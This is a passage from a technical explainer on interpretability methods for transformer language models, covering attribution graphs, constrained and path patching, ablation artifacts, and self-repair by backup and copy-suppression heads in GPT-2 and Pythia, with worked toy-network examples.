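Here a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every linear route from s to t, whether directly along the residual stream or through attention heads. The only non-linear step left is a threshold that determines whether t becomes active. Ameisen and colleagues compute the weights by propagating gradients backwards from t and blocking them at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the divisors.

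*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also uses this method, through the circuit-tracer tool, and notes that the resulting direct effects are exact but omit any influence on attention patterns. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to a diffusion model that processes text and images together, with edges between the two.

"Direct effect" has a broader meaning in this work. In the formula for DE, every other component keeps its saved output, so an effect that passes through a head doesn't count. In an attribution graph, heads keep their attention patterns but recompute what they copy, so an effect that passes through the copied information does count. Suppose that in the toy network B's pattern never changes and A affects only what B copies. The edge from A to the logit would then be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which combines A's own contribution with B's opposing effect. If A instead affected only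 B's attention pattern, the edge would be 1.0 and the graph wouldn't show the backup.

The graphs normally show only the features active on the prompt, so they also leave out backups made of inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that a single ablation would activate.

### Constrained patching

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, so Ameisen and colleagues test the graph by changing features in the original model. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to several layers. If they added its output at each of those layers while the model ran normally, they could count the same effect twice, because the change at an early layer may already have altered what later layers compute.

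Their solution, constrained patching, freezes the MLP layers within a chosen range. It takes the MLP outputs from the intact run, adjusts them for the changed feature, and holds them at those values, so the MLP layers in the range cannot react to the change or to one another. MLP layers after the range run normally, so knock-on effects can start there. Attention patterns stay frozen throughout.

The result depends on where the range ends. In one example, an 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The features for "Analytics" affect the answer mainly through other features in layer 13 and beyond, which promote parts of the acronym. If the range includes those layers, these later features cannot change, so suppressing "Analytics" has less effect.

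If the range ends at the layer that feature t reads from, changing s is mathematically guaranteed to affect t as the graph predicts, because the experiment freezes the same things as the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that this part of the result comes "for free". The experiment provides stronger evidence when it shows that the change in t then affects later features and the answer as predicted.

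To check this more broadly, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, each time freezing a short range of layers. The influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on later features. They also made the same changes in the substitute and the original model, keeping the original's attention patterns frozen. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The mismatch grew with each layer, more in size than in direction.

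Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalisation divisors over many layers makes the substitute model a poor guide to how strongly the original model would respond. In the original, each layer's normalisation adjusts to a change in the residual stream, but in the substitute it cannot. Freezing the divisor does improve the measurement of a single head's contribution.

### What frozen attention leaves unexplained

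Freezing attention patterns preserves where each head attends but leaves unexplained why it attends there. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the heads attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but omits the step that selected the right year.

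A graph of the IOI task made with frozen attention patterns would have the same gap. It would show the name movers copying "Mary", but not how the model chooses between the names. The heads that steer the name movers away from "John" do this by changing the name movers' attention patterns, which freezing prevents.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address part of this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A head computes attention scores, which softmax turns into weights. Each score is the dot product of two vectors, one from the attending position and one from the position it attends to. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum with one term per pair of features. Kamath and colleagues list the largest terms. They also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge, which identifies the heads whose scores need explaining.

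In the "Sally" example, some of the important terms involved a feature for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed this feature at "Sally", but only where the selected heads used it to compute their attention patterns. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to do it in fewer than half as many. They explain the difference by the Hydra effect, in which a later head starts attending to "Sally" when another head stops, but they have not yet tested this in detail. If they are right, some compensation works through attention patterns, and attribution graphs with frozen patterns exclude it by design.

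Positions also compete for attention weight, since a high score at one takes weight away from the rest. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, but they still have to find the important competing ones by hand. Their version also uses a different kind of feature, and effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University instead replaces both attention and MLP layers with interpretable units. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users of that site can now generate such graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B.

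### States that no input produces

Rushing and Nanda object that any kind of ablation can give the network a combination of internal values that no input would produce. The model was not trained on such states, so it may respond erratically, and some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of this. Their main example is the leak through layer normalisation, which occurs because ablation changes the size of the residual stream.

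Freezing later activations can still put the network in a state that no input produces. In the toy network, any input u gives A = u, B = 0 and E = −0.3u. Setting A to 0 while freezing B and E at their values for u = 1 gives A = 0 and E = −0.3, which no input can produce. Ordinary ablation has the same problem, because it gives B = 0.5 and B is 0 on every input.

The effect of the impossible state depends on whether any component has to compute something from it. If the experimenter freezes all later components and the final divisor, no component has to. The remaining steps are an addition and a multiplication by fixed numbers, so the result is exactly the direct effect, even if the model would otherwise behave strangely in that state. Pearl's definition of a direct effect requires this combination of changed and frozen activations anyway.

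Partial freezing is more open to the objection, because the free components receive and respond to a mixture of altered and saved values. The 2.8B Pythia model, for example, lost twice the contribution removed. The extra loss may come from harmful responses that also occur in an ordinary ablation, where the backups offset them, or the mixture itself may have caused those responses. Comparing the losses cannot distinguish these explanations. As a control, Gupta and colleagues also froze heads that barely respond to the ablation, which tests whether freezing itself does damage but not how the free components respond to the mixture.

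One remedy is to keep the network closer to its normal states. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalisation, altering a single path instead of a whole component, or avoiding zero ablation. Their results for head 11.2 support avoiding zero ablation, since it shrank the residual stream on every token. Freezing the normalisation has a drawback, because the divisor then no longer matches the vector it divides. Ahmad and colleagues place zero and mean ablation on a common scale, which shows whether a replacement value lies within the normal range or far outside it.

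Researchers can also check whether a finding holds under a different intervention, as Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did in *Conditional Co-Ablation* for the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. They looked for heads whose removal matters more once the three name movers have been removed. To rule out rescaling as the cause, they repeated the test with all normalisation divisors frozen at their values from the intact model. The known backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, while the average change for other heads fell below zero.

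Freezing the divisors made the backups easier to identify. The probability that a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head rose from 0.941 to 0.983. This rules out rescaling as the main source of the signal. However, the network was still in an unusual state because the name movers' outputs were missing.

Gupta and colleagues found compensation without removing any output. They reduced the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, deliberately using poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the model's logit difference fell by only 0.54.

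## Do later parts react to an ablation, or were they already opposing the removed part?

Freezing measures how much later components restore after an ablation, but it doesn't show whether they replace the removed part, as B does in the toy network, or only stop cancelling it, as E does. Researchers have found both responses in language models, but they disagree about how much each contributes and whether the two are as distinct as they are in the toy network.

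### Opposition that fades

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, is a well-studied example of an eraser. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes what it does on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The paper calls this copy suppression.

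The head's weights show the same pattern. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues then removed everything except copy suppression from the head's output, the head kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions.

On the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction, so head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues measured how much this ablation changed each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the total change.

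Much of the rest came from backup heads. When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit, while the backup heads attend to it less and would otherwise raise its logit. Removing the name movers therefore makes the negative heads lower the "Mary" logit less and the backup heads raise it more.

The two kinds of head also seem to respond to different signals. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part along the output direction for "Mary" from the change that the ablation makes to later heads' inputs, most backup heads responded much as before. Something else in the name movers' output must therefore control them, but the researchers did not identify it.

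Copy suppression can produce a backup. If an experimenter ablates head 10.7, the token that head would have suppressed keeps a high logit, and head 11.10 suppresses that token more strongly. Head 11.10 follows the same rule whichever heads are removed, so it counts as an eraser if the experimenter removes the name movers and as a backup if the experimenter removes head 10.7.

### A few neurons, different on each prompt

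MLP layers also erase, and Rushing and Nanda traced this to single neurons. They ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, just before the last MLP layer, and selected the 2% of tokens on which that layer compensated most. On each token, the neuron that contributed most to the compensation had usually been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so they would have missed the erasure if they had measured only the layer's total effect.

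A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the neuron in the last layer that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one ablated head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens where that head mattered most. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer also change slightly, with increases and decreases that largely cancel out.

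The neurons involved also vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the selected tokens. A list of erasing neurons compiled on one set of prompts may therefore be of little use on another, so these neurons are harder to freeze than heads like 10.7.

### Heads that stand in for others

The evidence for substitution is strongest on the IOI task. Gong and colleagues measured the combined direct contribution of the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing the name movers raised it from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, while the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Freezing the backups at their original outputs reduced the logit difference by a further 0.57. These heads already contributed toward "Mary" in the intact model and contributed more after the ablation, so weaker suppression alone cannot explain their response.

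The dominant response can vary even between models of the same family. Gupta and colleagues also traced where the compensation in their Pythia ablations came from. Positive figures in the table represent contributions that offset the loss.

| Model | Contribution removed | Weaker copy suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
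| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

In the 410M model, most of the compensation comes from copy-suppression heads opposing the answer less after the ablation. In the 1B and 1.4B models, nearly all of it comes from other heads. These two groups don't exactly match erasers and backups, because Gupta and colleagues counted only two copy-suppression heads per model. A head that opposed the answer in some other way would be counted among the "other heads".

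They also found that the two groups respond to different things. They removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input to selected later heads, leaving it in place elsewhere. The copy-suppression heads still suppressed less, as they would if they read the retrieved name directly, but the backup heads hardly changed. The backups' trigger seems to reach them through other components, so altering only the direct connection from a retrieval head to a backup could lead an experimenter to wrongly conclude that the backup does not respond to that retrieval head.

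### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that these findings have a common explanation, which ordinary ablation cannot reveal because it measures the network only twice, intact and ablated. With only those two measurements, a component that switches on when a signal disappears can look identical to one that responds in proportion to the signal. They therefore changed the signal in steps.

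In Ahmad and colleagues' main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts. The score is the average logit of the tokens for the correct verdict minus the average for the wrong one. In each of four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), they found a "core" of one or two MLP neurons. Giving these neurons the values they take on the partner prompt removed 53% to 57% of the total score.

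Let a be a core neuron's value on one prompt and a′ its value on the partner prompt. Their midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and their difference is Δ = a′ − a. A dose λ sets the neuron to

value = m − λΔ/2

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its original value. At λ = 0 it sits at the midpoint, which carries no information about which statement is true, and at λ = −1 it takes the partner's value. Any ablation that sets the neuron to a value v therefore corresponds to a dose:

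λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes beyond a full reversal. On the false statement the dose is +2, which amplifies the original signal instead of removing it.

Mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average if the reference texts include both classes equally, but the dose on a single pair can be much larger when the neuron's two values are close together. The largest dose Ahmad and colleagues recorded was 5.1. Resample ablation from the same balanced set gives a dose near 1 or near −1, depending on whether the replacement text belongs to the same class. Some of the variation between prompts may therefore come from unequal doses.

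To measure a later component at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues replaced its value with the one it takes on the partner prompt, where they had applied the same dose to the core. The resulting fall in the score is the component's contribution, E. They fitted a straight line to it:

E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is what the component contributes without the core's signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on that signal. They call a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. One neuron in Gemma's layer 38 has γ = −0.73 and, on true statements, an own contribution of −0.33. According to its line, it lowers the score by 1.06 in the intact model, lowers it by 0.33 when the core carries no signal, and raises it by 0.40 when the signal is fully reversed.

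Ahmad and colleagues used only the weights to choose which components to test, selecting those whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Of the 81 components that come after a core neuron, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted the lines at doses 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½, where the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Components whose input weights lined up more closely with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). This suggests that the slope reflects connections learned in training, although the alignment could not predict the slope's sign.

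The results are good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it follows a straight line. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error at the half doses. The response also levels off beyond a full reversal, so the line no longer applies there. The choice of components limits what the count of 52 counterweights can show, because a search for other kinds of output might give a different ratio. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out a component that is unconnected to the core in the intact model but switches on after an ablation.

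### Counterweights on the IOI task

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and 300 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names swapped within each pair. Of the published circuit's ten heads in later layers, seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. Five of these seven were backup name movers. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two other heads barely responded. The last, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight once Ahmad and colleagues also applied the dose to head 10.7.

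They conclude that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a connection already active in the intact model. The toy network shows why a negative slope cannot settle whether a part reacts to the ablation or was already opposing A. In this example, the signal u is 1 on the original prompt and −1 on the partner prompt. A dose of λ sets A to λ while u stays at 1, so B writes 0.5 × (1 − λ) and E writes −0.3 × λ. As λ falls from 1 to 0, B rises from 0 to 0.5 and E rises from −0.3 to 0. Subtracting each part's value on the partner prompt doubles both outputs but leaves their slopes negative, so B and E would both count as counterweights.

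B and E differ at λ = 1, where B contributes nothing and E lowers the answer's logit. A negative slope shows that a component counteracts changes in A's signal, but not that it was lowering the answer's logit before the ablation. The backup name movers, for example, were already adding a combined 0.57 logits in favour of "Mary".

Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "already there" means. B already depends on A in the intact network, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, even though B writes nothing in that network. Gong and colleagues found that the backup name movers respond more strongly as more name movers are removed, which also fits a gradual dependence better than a single switch.

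### Why would a network have this capacity?

Nobody ablates a model's heads in ordinary use, so it is unclear why training would produce compensation. Dropout is one possible reason, though probably not the full explanation. It randomly sets some activations to zero during training, so a network might learn to manage without the parts it keeps losing. But the Pythia models were trained without dropout, and Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair in them on ordinary text, while McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression.

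Copy suppression was weaker in Pythia than in GPT-2 small, so dropout might still strengthen it. The comparison can't establish that, because GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to score them, while Pythia uses separate matrices. Sharing the matrix tends to make GPT-2 predict the current token again, and McDougall and colleagues suggest that negative heads may form partly to suppress this.

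They also suggest that negative heads keep the model from becoming overconfident. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 made GPT-2 small underconfident overall instead of slightly overconfident. If this is why such heads form, compensation is a side effect of a mechanism that helps the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader possibility, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional answer, and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. Several heads can do the same task, and the first to do it also leaves a signal that the task is done. Ablating that head removes the signal, so a later head does the task instead.

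Two of their experiments support this hypothesis. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups began to move names, so both groups seem to respond to the same cue. They also added a head's own output back into its input. The more they added, the less head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium contributed, as expected if its output signals that the task is done. But other heads contributed more under the same treatment, which the hypothesis explains less easily.

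Results from Gupta and colleagues also fit repeated correction. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rose above its final value partway through the network and then fell, while in the 6.9B and 12B models it was highest at the end. The smallest model also had more copy suppression than the largest (1.1 logits compared with 0.2). The midway peak disappeared when they compared the right name with the average of all other tokens instead of the repeated name, so it may be specific to the choice between the two names. Ahmad and colleagues cite further support from a 2025 study by Patrawala and colleagues, which found that layers reduce the effects of the layers just before them.

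The hypothesis does not fit every task. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that later heads do not seem to replace induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, or the heads that attend to the previous token. Some tasks also need several heads to work in a fixed order. On the IOI task, for example, the name movers depend on earlier heads to steer them away from "John", which is hard to describe as a series of independent attempts at the answer.

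Compensation could also be part of a more general tolerance for missing information. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers to continue intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. When they then corrupted 40% of the numbers, but not the last one, the ten-layer model still gave the correct next number about half the time. Disabling the content-based attention of half or even all of the heads in one layer made little difference to this accuracy on average.

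These models tolerated corrupted input without training on it, so a network may not need damage in training to tolerate damage later. But Garg and Beck treat recovery from corrupted input as a separate problem from self-repair. That distinction is reasonable because the model can recover by relying on the uncorrupted numbers, which still reveal the pattern, without any component replacing another. The models were also trained with 10% dropout, so these results can't rule out the dropout explanation. Further training on half-corrupted sequences raised the tolerated corruption from 40% to 90%. Testing whether that training also improved compensation for ablated heads would show more directly whether the two abilities are related.

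### What the experimenter can see beforehand

How to interpret an ordinary ablation depends on the source of the compensation. If the toy network contained only A and E, its logit would be 0.7, and ablating A would remove all of it. That accurately measures A's net contribution after E cancels part of it, and the direct effect of 1.0 would overstate it. If the network contained only A and B, the logit would be 1.0, and ablating A would remove only 0.5, even though A had supplied the entire logit. In that case, the direct effect better reflects how the intact network works.

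An experimenter can estimate released opposition before an ablation by adding up the negative contributions of the components that oppose the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by 0.41 logits in the intact model, slightly more than the 0.32 that the ten-head ablation released. The total is only a rough ceiling because some opposing components may not depend on the removed part and so keep opposing the answer. Others, like the Gemma neuron, may start to support the answer if the dose is large enough.

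No such estimate is possible for a completely silent backup. Gong and colleagues proved that such a backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, the effect of ablating it alone, and the output's sensitivity to it. Weakening a component by several different amounts can show whether its backup responds gradually or only past a threshold, but only if the experimenter chooses the component that the backup compensates for.

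## How does path patching isolate one route through a network?

Ablating a component changes what every later component receives from it. Path patching changes only what one chosen destination receives, so an experimenter can cut the connection from A to its backup B while A still supplies the answer. Wang and colleagues introduced the method to separate a head's direct influence on the logits from its influence through other heads, then used it to find which heads the name movers depend on.

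### Four forward passes

To test a route, the experimenter chooses a sender, one or more receivers and a pair of inputs. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the sender is always an attention head. The receiver is either the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, or a later head's queries, keys or values. A head compares the query from its current position with a key from every position it could attend to, which determines where it attends. It then copies the values from there.

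The original input is an IOI prompt. The new input is the same sentence with three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice and no name is the obvious answer. The experimenter then runs the model four times:

1. Run the new input and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original input and save the same outputs.
3. Run the original input again, but give the sender its output from the new input and freeze all the other heads at their original outputs. Let the MLP layers and normalisations recompute, and record what the receiver would take in.
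4. Run the original input once more with only the receiver changed, to the value recorded in pass 3. Let everything else respond.

Because pass 3 freezes the other heads, the sender can affect the receiver only through the residual stream or MLP layers. In pass 4, the sender has its original output again, so the change enters the network only at the receiver. The resulting change in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of inputs, measures how much the model relies on that route.

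Compensation can return in pass 4, because every component after the receiver runs normally. If the receiver is a name mover's query, the name mover attends to other names and copies something else, and later heads respond to what it writes, as they would after an ordinary ablation. For example, head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less. If the receiver is the final residual stream, no head or MLP layer comes after it, so only the final normalisation can respond.

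Even then, MLP layers can compensate in pass 3, because Wang and colleagues recompute them. This form of path patching would not block the MLP responses that McGrath and colleagues found in Chinchilla 7B. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) avoids this by treating each MLP layer as a separate node on a route. It examines how GPT-2 small completes a span of years with a later year. One of its tests changes only what MLP layer 10 sends directly to the logits, and another changes only what attention layer 10 sends to the logits through MLP layer 10.

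### The routes out of A

In the toy network, suppose that the new input carries no signal, so u = 0 and all three components write 0. The experimenter can then patch each route out of A separately:

| Route patched | A's term | B's term | E's term | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | |
| A to output, B and E frozen | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| A to output, B frozen, E recomputed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
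| A to B | 1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 | +0.5 |
| A to E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.3 |

Wang and colleagues' version recomputes E, so it gives −0.7 for the route from A to the output. Treating E as a separate stop gives −1.0.

Patching the route from A to B shows B acting as a backup. B receives A = 0 while u is still 1, so it writes 0.5, and the logit rises to 1.2 because A is still contributing 1. Cutting this connection improves the answer, so a search only for drops in the logit would discard the connection.

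Patching the routes from A to the output, to B and to E changes the logit by −1.0, +0.5 and +0.3 respectively. These changes add up to −0.2, the total effect of ablating A, but they match it exactly only because the toy network is linear.

Path patching that starts from the output would miss B, as Oskin's backward search would, because B writes 0 on both inputs. So the experimenter has to think of testing the route from A to B.

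In a real network, patching the path between even the right pair of heads may have little effect, because the signal that triggers a backup can arrive through other components, as it seems to in the Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues studied. The slopes that Ahmad and colleagues measured avoid this problem because they cover every route from the core neurons to a later component and from there to the verdict, but for the same reason they don't show which route carries the signal.

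### Tracing the IOI circuit back from the logits

Wang and colleagues first used the final residual stream as the receiver and tried every head at the last position as the sender. They identified the three name movers because patching them sharply lowered the logit difference, and the two negative name movers because patching them raised it.

Next, Wang and colleagues made the name movers the receivers. They patched only the queries at the last position. They left out the values because name movers seem to copy whatever they attend to, and the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little about the task. Patching any of four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) through this route lowered the logit difference. When they patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named these four the S-inhibition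 heads (S stands for the subject, "John"), which steer the name movers away from "John".

The S-inhibition heads attend mainly from the last position to the second "John", so Wang and colleagues next used these heads' values at the second "John" as receivers and found four more heads. Two attend from the second "John" to the first and seem to detect the repetition. The other two are induction heads, which attend to the word after the first "John". Finally, Wang and colleagues used the induction heads' keys as receivers and found heads 2.2 and 4.11, which attend to the previous token and so record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it. The finished circuit has 26 heads, including the eight backups, which they found by repeating the first step with the name movers removed.

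Path patching shows that the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries, but not what information they send. To find that out, Wang and colleagues went back to replacing the heads' whole outputs and letting the rest of the model respond. They gave two reasons for the change, both about compensation: later name movers depend on earlier ones, and so do the negative heads, and path patching ignores these interactions. The replacement outputs came from prompts that changed which name was repeated, where it first occurred, or both. A simple formula fitted the results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

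logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 when the heads carry the original information and −1 when they carry the opposite. The "name" variable is 0 when the name is random. The S-inhibition heads therefore influence the name movers mostly through the position of the first "John", and less through the name itself.

### Switching off paths instead of components

Pearl had defined the quantity that path patching measures in 2001, under the name path-specific effect. Suppose that X affects Y through the chain X → Z → W → Y, but X also affects W directly and Z also affects Y directly. To measure the effect along the chain alone, an experimenter cannot freeze Z or W, because both have to change. Pearl's solution is to control what each variable receives instead of what value it takes:

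effect = f_Y(z*, f_W(f_Z(x), x*)) − f_Y(z*, w*)

Each function f computes a variable's value from its inputs, x is the new value of X, and stars mark original values. W receives the new value of Z while Y still receives the original, so Z has two values at once.

Causal inference researchers call a variable like Z a recanting witness, after a witness who gives two different accounts. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, when a causal graph has no hidden variables, data can determine a path-specific effect if and only if the path has no recanting witness. In the toy network, A is a recanting witness for the path from the signal through A to B, because B must receive A = 0 while the output receives A = 1. The experimenter solves this problem by taking the two values from different runs. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy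 of Interventions* (2014) calls a change to a single connection an edge intervention and shows how such changes can represent direct and indirect effects.

In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around every component as well as through it. According to Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, a component's measured effect therefore depends on what the rest of the network is carrying. They patched whole heads in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of IOI and three-name prompts. Putting head 9.9's three-name output into the IOI run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, while the reverse patch raised it by 2.575.

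In a linear network, the two figures would be equal. We would expect the low figure if other heads compensate in the original run. Suppression may also contribute. Head 10.7 suppresses a name by attending back to it. "Mary" does not occur in the three-name prompt, so head 10.7 probably can't counteract head 9.9 there.

The direction of patching also changes which heads look important. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues inserted the outputs of the four backups that behave most like name movers into the three-name run, those heads ranked between 4th and 12th of 144. They ranked between 15th and 128th when their outputs were replaced in the original run. The heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern, with almost no effect in the three-name run, because their output is useful only alongside the rest of the original computation. Wang and colleagues' path patching puts new values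 into an original run, so it would probably favour the detecting heads and underrate the backups in the same way.

### Giving each path its own input

Patching one sender and one receiver tests a single link. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to explanations made up of any number of paths from the input to the output. Paths usually share components, so they copy every shared part of the network until each path has its own copy of the input. In the toy network, this gives four copies of the signal:

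logit = u₁ + 0.5 × (u₂ − u₃) − 0.3 × u₄

Here u₁ passes through A to the output, u₂ passes through B, u₃ passes through A and then B, and u₄ passes through A and then E. When all four are equal, the copied network gives the same output as the original.

An explanation is a list of the paths that matter. The experimenter gives those paths the original input x and gives all the others a different input x′. If the list is right, the output should hardly change. The average unexplained effect (AUE) measures how much it does change:

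AUE = average of |G(x) − G_H(x, x′)|

G is the full network and G_H is the copied network with the two inputs divided up in this way. (Other measures of difference can replace the absolute value.) Replacing the input on every path gives the average total effect (ATE), which sets the scale:

proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE

In the toy network with u = 1 and u′ = 0, the ATE is 0.7. Different lists of paths score as follows:

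| Paths that keep the original signal | Logit | Unexplained | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1.0 | 0.3 | 57% |
| u₁ and u₄ | 0.7 | 0 | 100% |
| u₁, u₄ and u₂ | 1.2 | 0.5 | 29% |
| All four | 0.7 | 0 | 100% |

An explanation that leaves out the backup altogether gets a perfect score, because B's two paths cancel. Adding only one of these paths makes the score much worse, even though that path is real.

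This happens because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose to use the same x′ for every path outside the list, partly so that paths which always cancel count as unimportant. If u₂ and u₃ received different inputs, B would no longer write 0, which would reveal the omission. But if three components compute the same thing and the network averages them, giving each a different input produces an average that might never occur naturally, and later components may behave strangely. Using one x′ also saves much computation. Causal scrubbing, a broader method that includes path patching as a special case, generally samples more inputs.

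### Explaining induction one path at a time

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. If "Nathan" has appeared earlier in a text, the model predicts "athan" after a later "N". In the standard explanation, a first-layer head marks each token with the one before it, so "athan" carries the information that "N" came before. An induction head in the second layer then uses this information to attend to "athan" and copy it.

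They used 100,000 web texts to test how much of the behavior of two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, this explains. On their scale, 0% corresponds to the claim that no path through these heads matters, and 100% means matching the original model's loss (its prediction error) on every token.

| Explanation | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard explanation only | 28.2% |
| With extra paths through first-layer heads at the same position | 48.6% |
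| With up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| With paths for general copying by head 1.5 | 73.5% |

Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position and write a transformed copy of the token there. The induction heads' queries and values evidently depend on these copies as well as on the tokens that arrive directly along the residual stream. The standard explanation includes only the direct route. Adding the paths through those first-layer heads raised the score from 64.1% to 86.2% for the values alone and from 48.7% to 72.6% for the queries alone.

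The keys hardly improved, from about 53% to 55.8%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had so far allowed the keys to depend only on the copied token and the one before it, so they suspected that earlier tokens mattered. Another first-layer head attends to several recent tokens, which would let the model match a longer sequence before copying what followed it. Allowing a window of three tokens in both keys and queries gave the rise to 55.2%.

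To find what the explanation still missed, they looked at which tokens in a news article the patched model predicted worse than the original model. Many were names that had appeared earlier, such as "Newport". Head 1.5 also seems to raise the probability of certain earlier tokens whether or not the preceding words match, which they call parroting. The explanation left out about a quarter of the effect on tokens where induction helps, but more than half on uncommon repeated tokens. Adding the paths that parroting needs brought the score to 73.5%.

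The low first score was therefore more informative than a qualitative check would have been. Attention patterns alone had already suggested that these were induction heads, and the standard account of them is correct but incomplete. Over a quarter of what they do on ordinary text was still unexplained at the end.

### What a high score leaves open

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a majority vote to show what their measure, the AUE, cannot detect. Suppose a network's output is the majority vote of five identical voters, and an explanation lists only three. Those three always agree, so they settle the result whatever input the other two receive. The AUE is therefore zero even though the explanation omits two voters, and it would be zero for any other three. Roughly the same thing happens when several related cues feed into a function that levels off, because most of the cues together are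 enough to push it to its limit.

A zero AUE therefore shows that the listed paths are sufficient, but the list may still be incomplete. An explanation with zero AUE can leave out backups, just as it can leave out the two extra voters. On prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that eight of GPT-2 small's 144 heads recovered 98.0% of the effect. The other 136 heads may still contribute to the task, and another set of eight might also have worked.

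Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, found a case of this kind in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model predicts the next argument in a function's documentation. They compared a circuit found by path patching with one found by pruning, which deletes heads that score low on a measure of importance that takes little compute. The pruned circuit did the task better, despite lacking some of the heads in the path-patching circuit. They concluded that the path-patching circuit may not be the only valid one.

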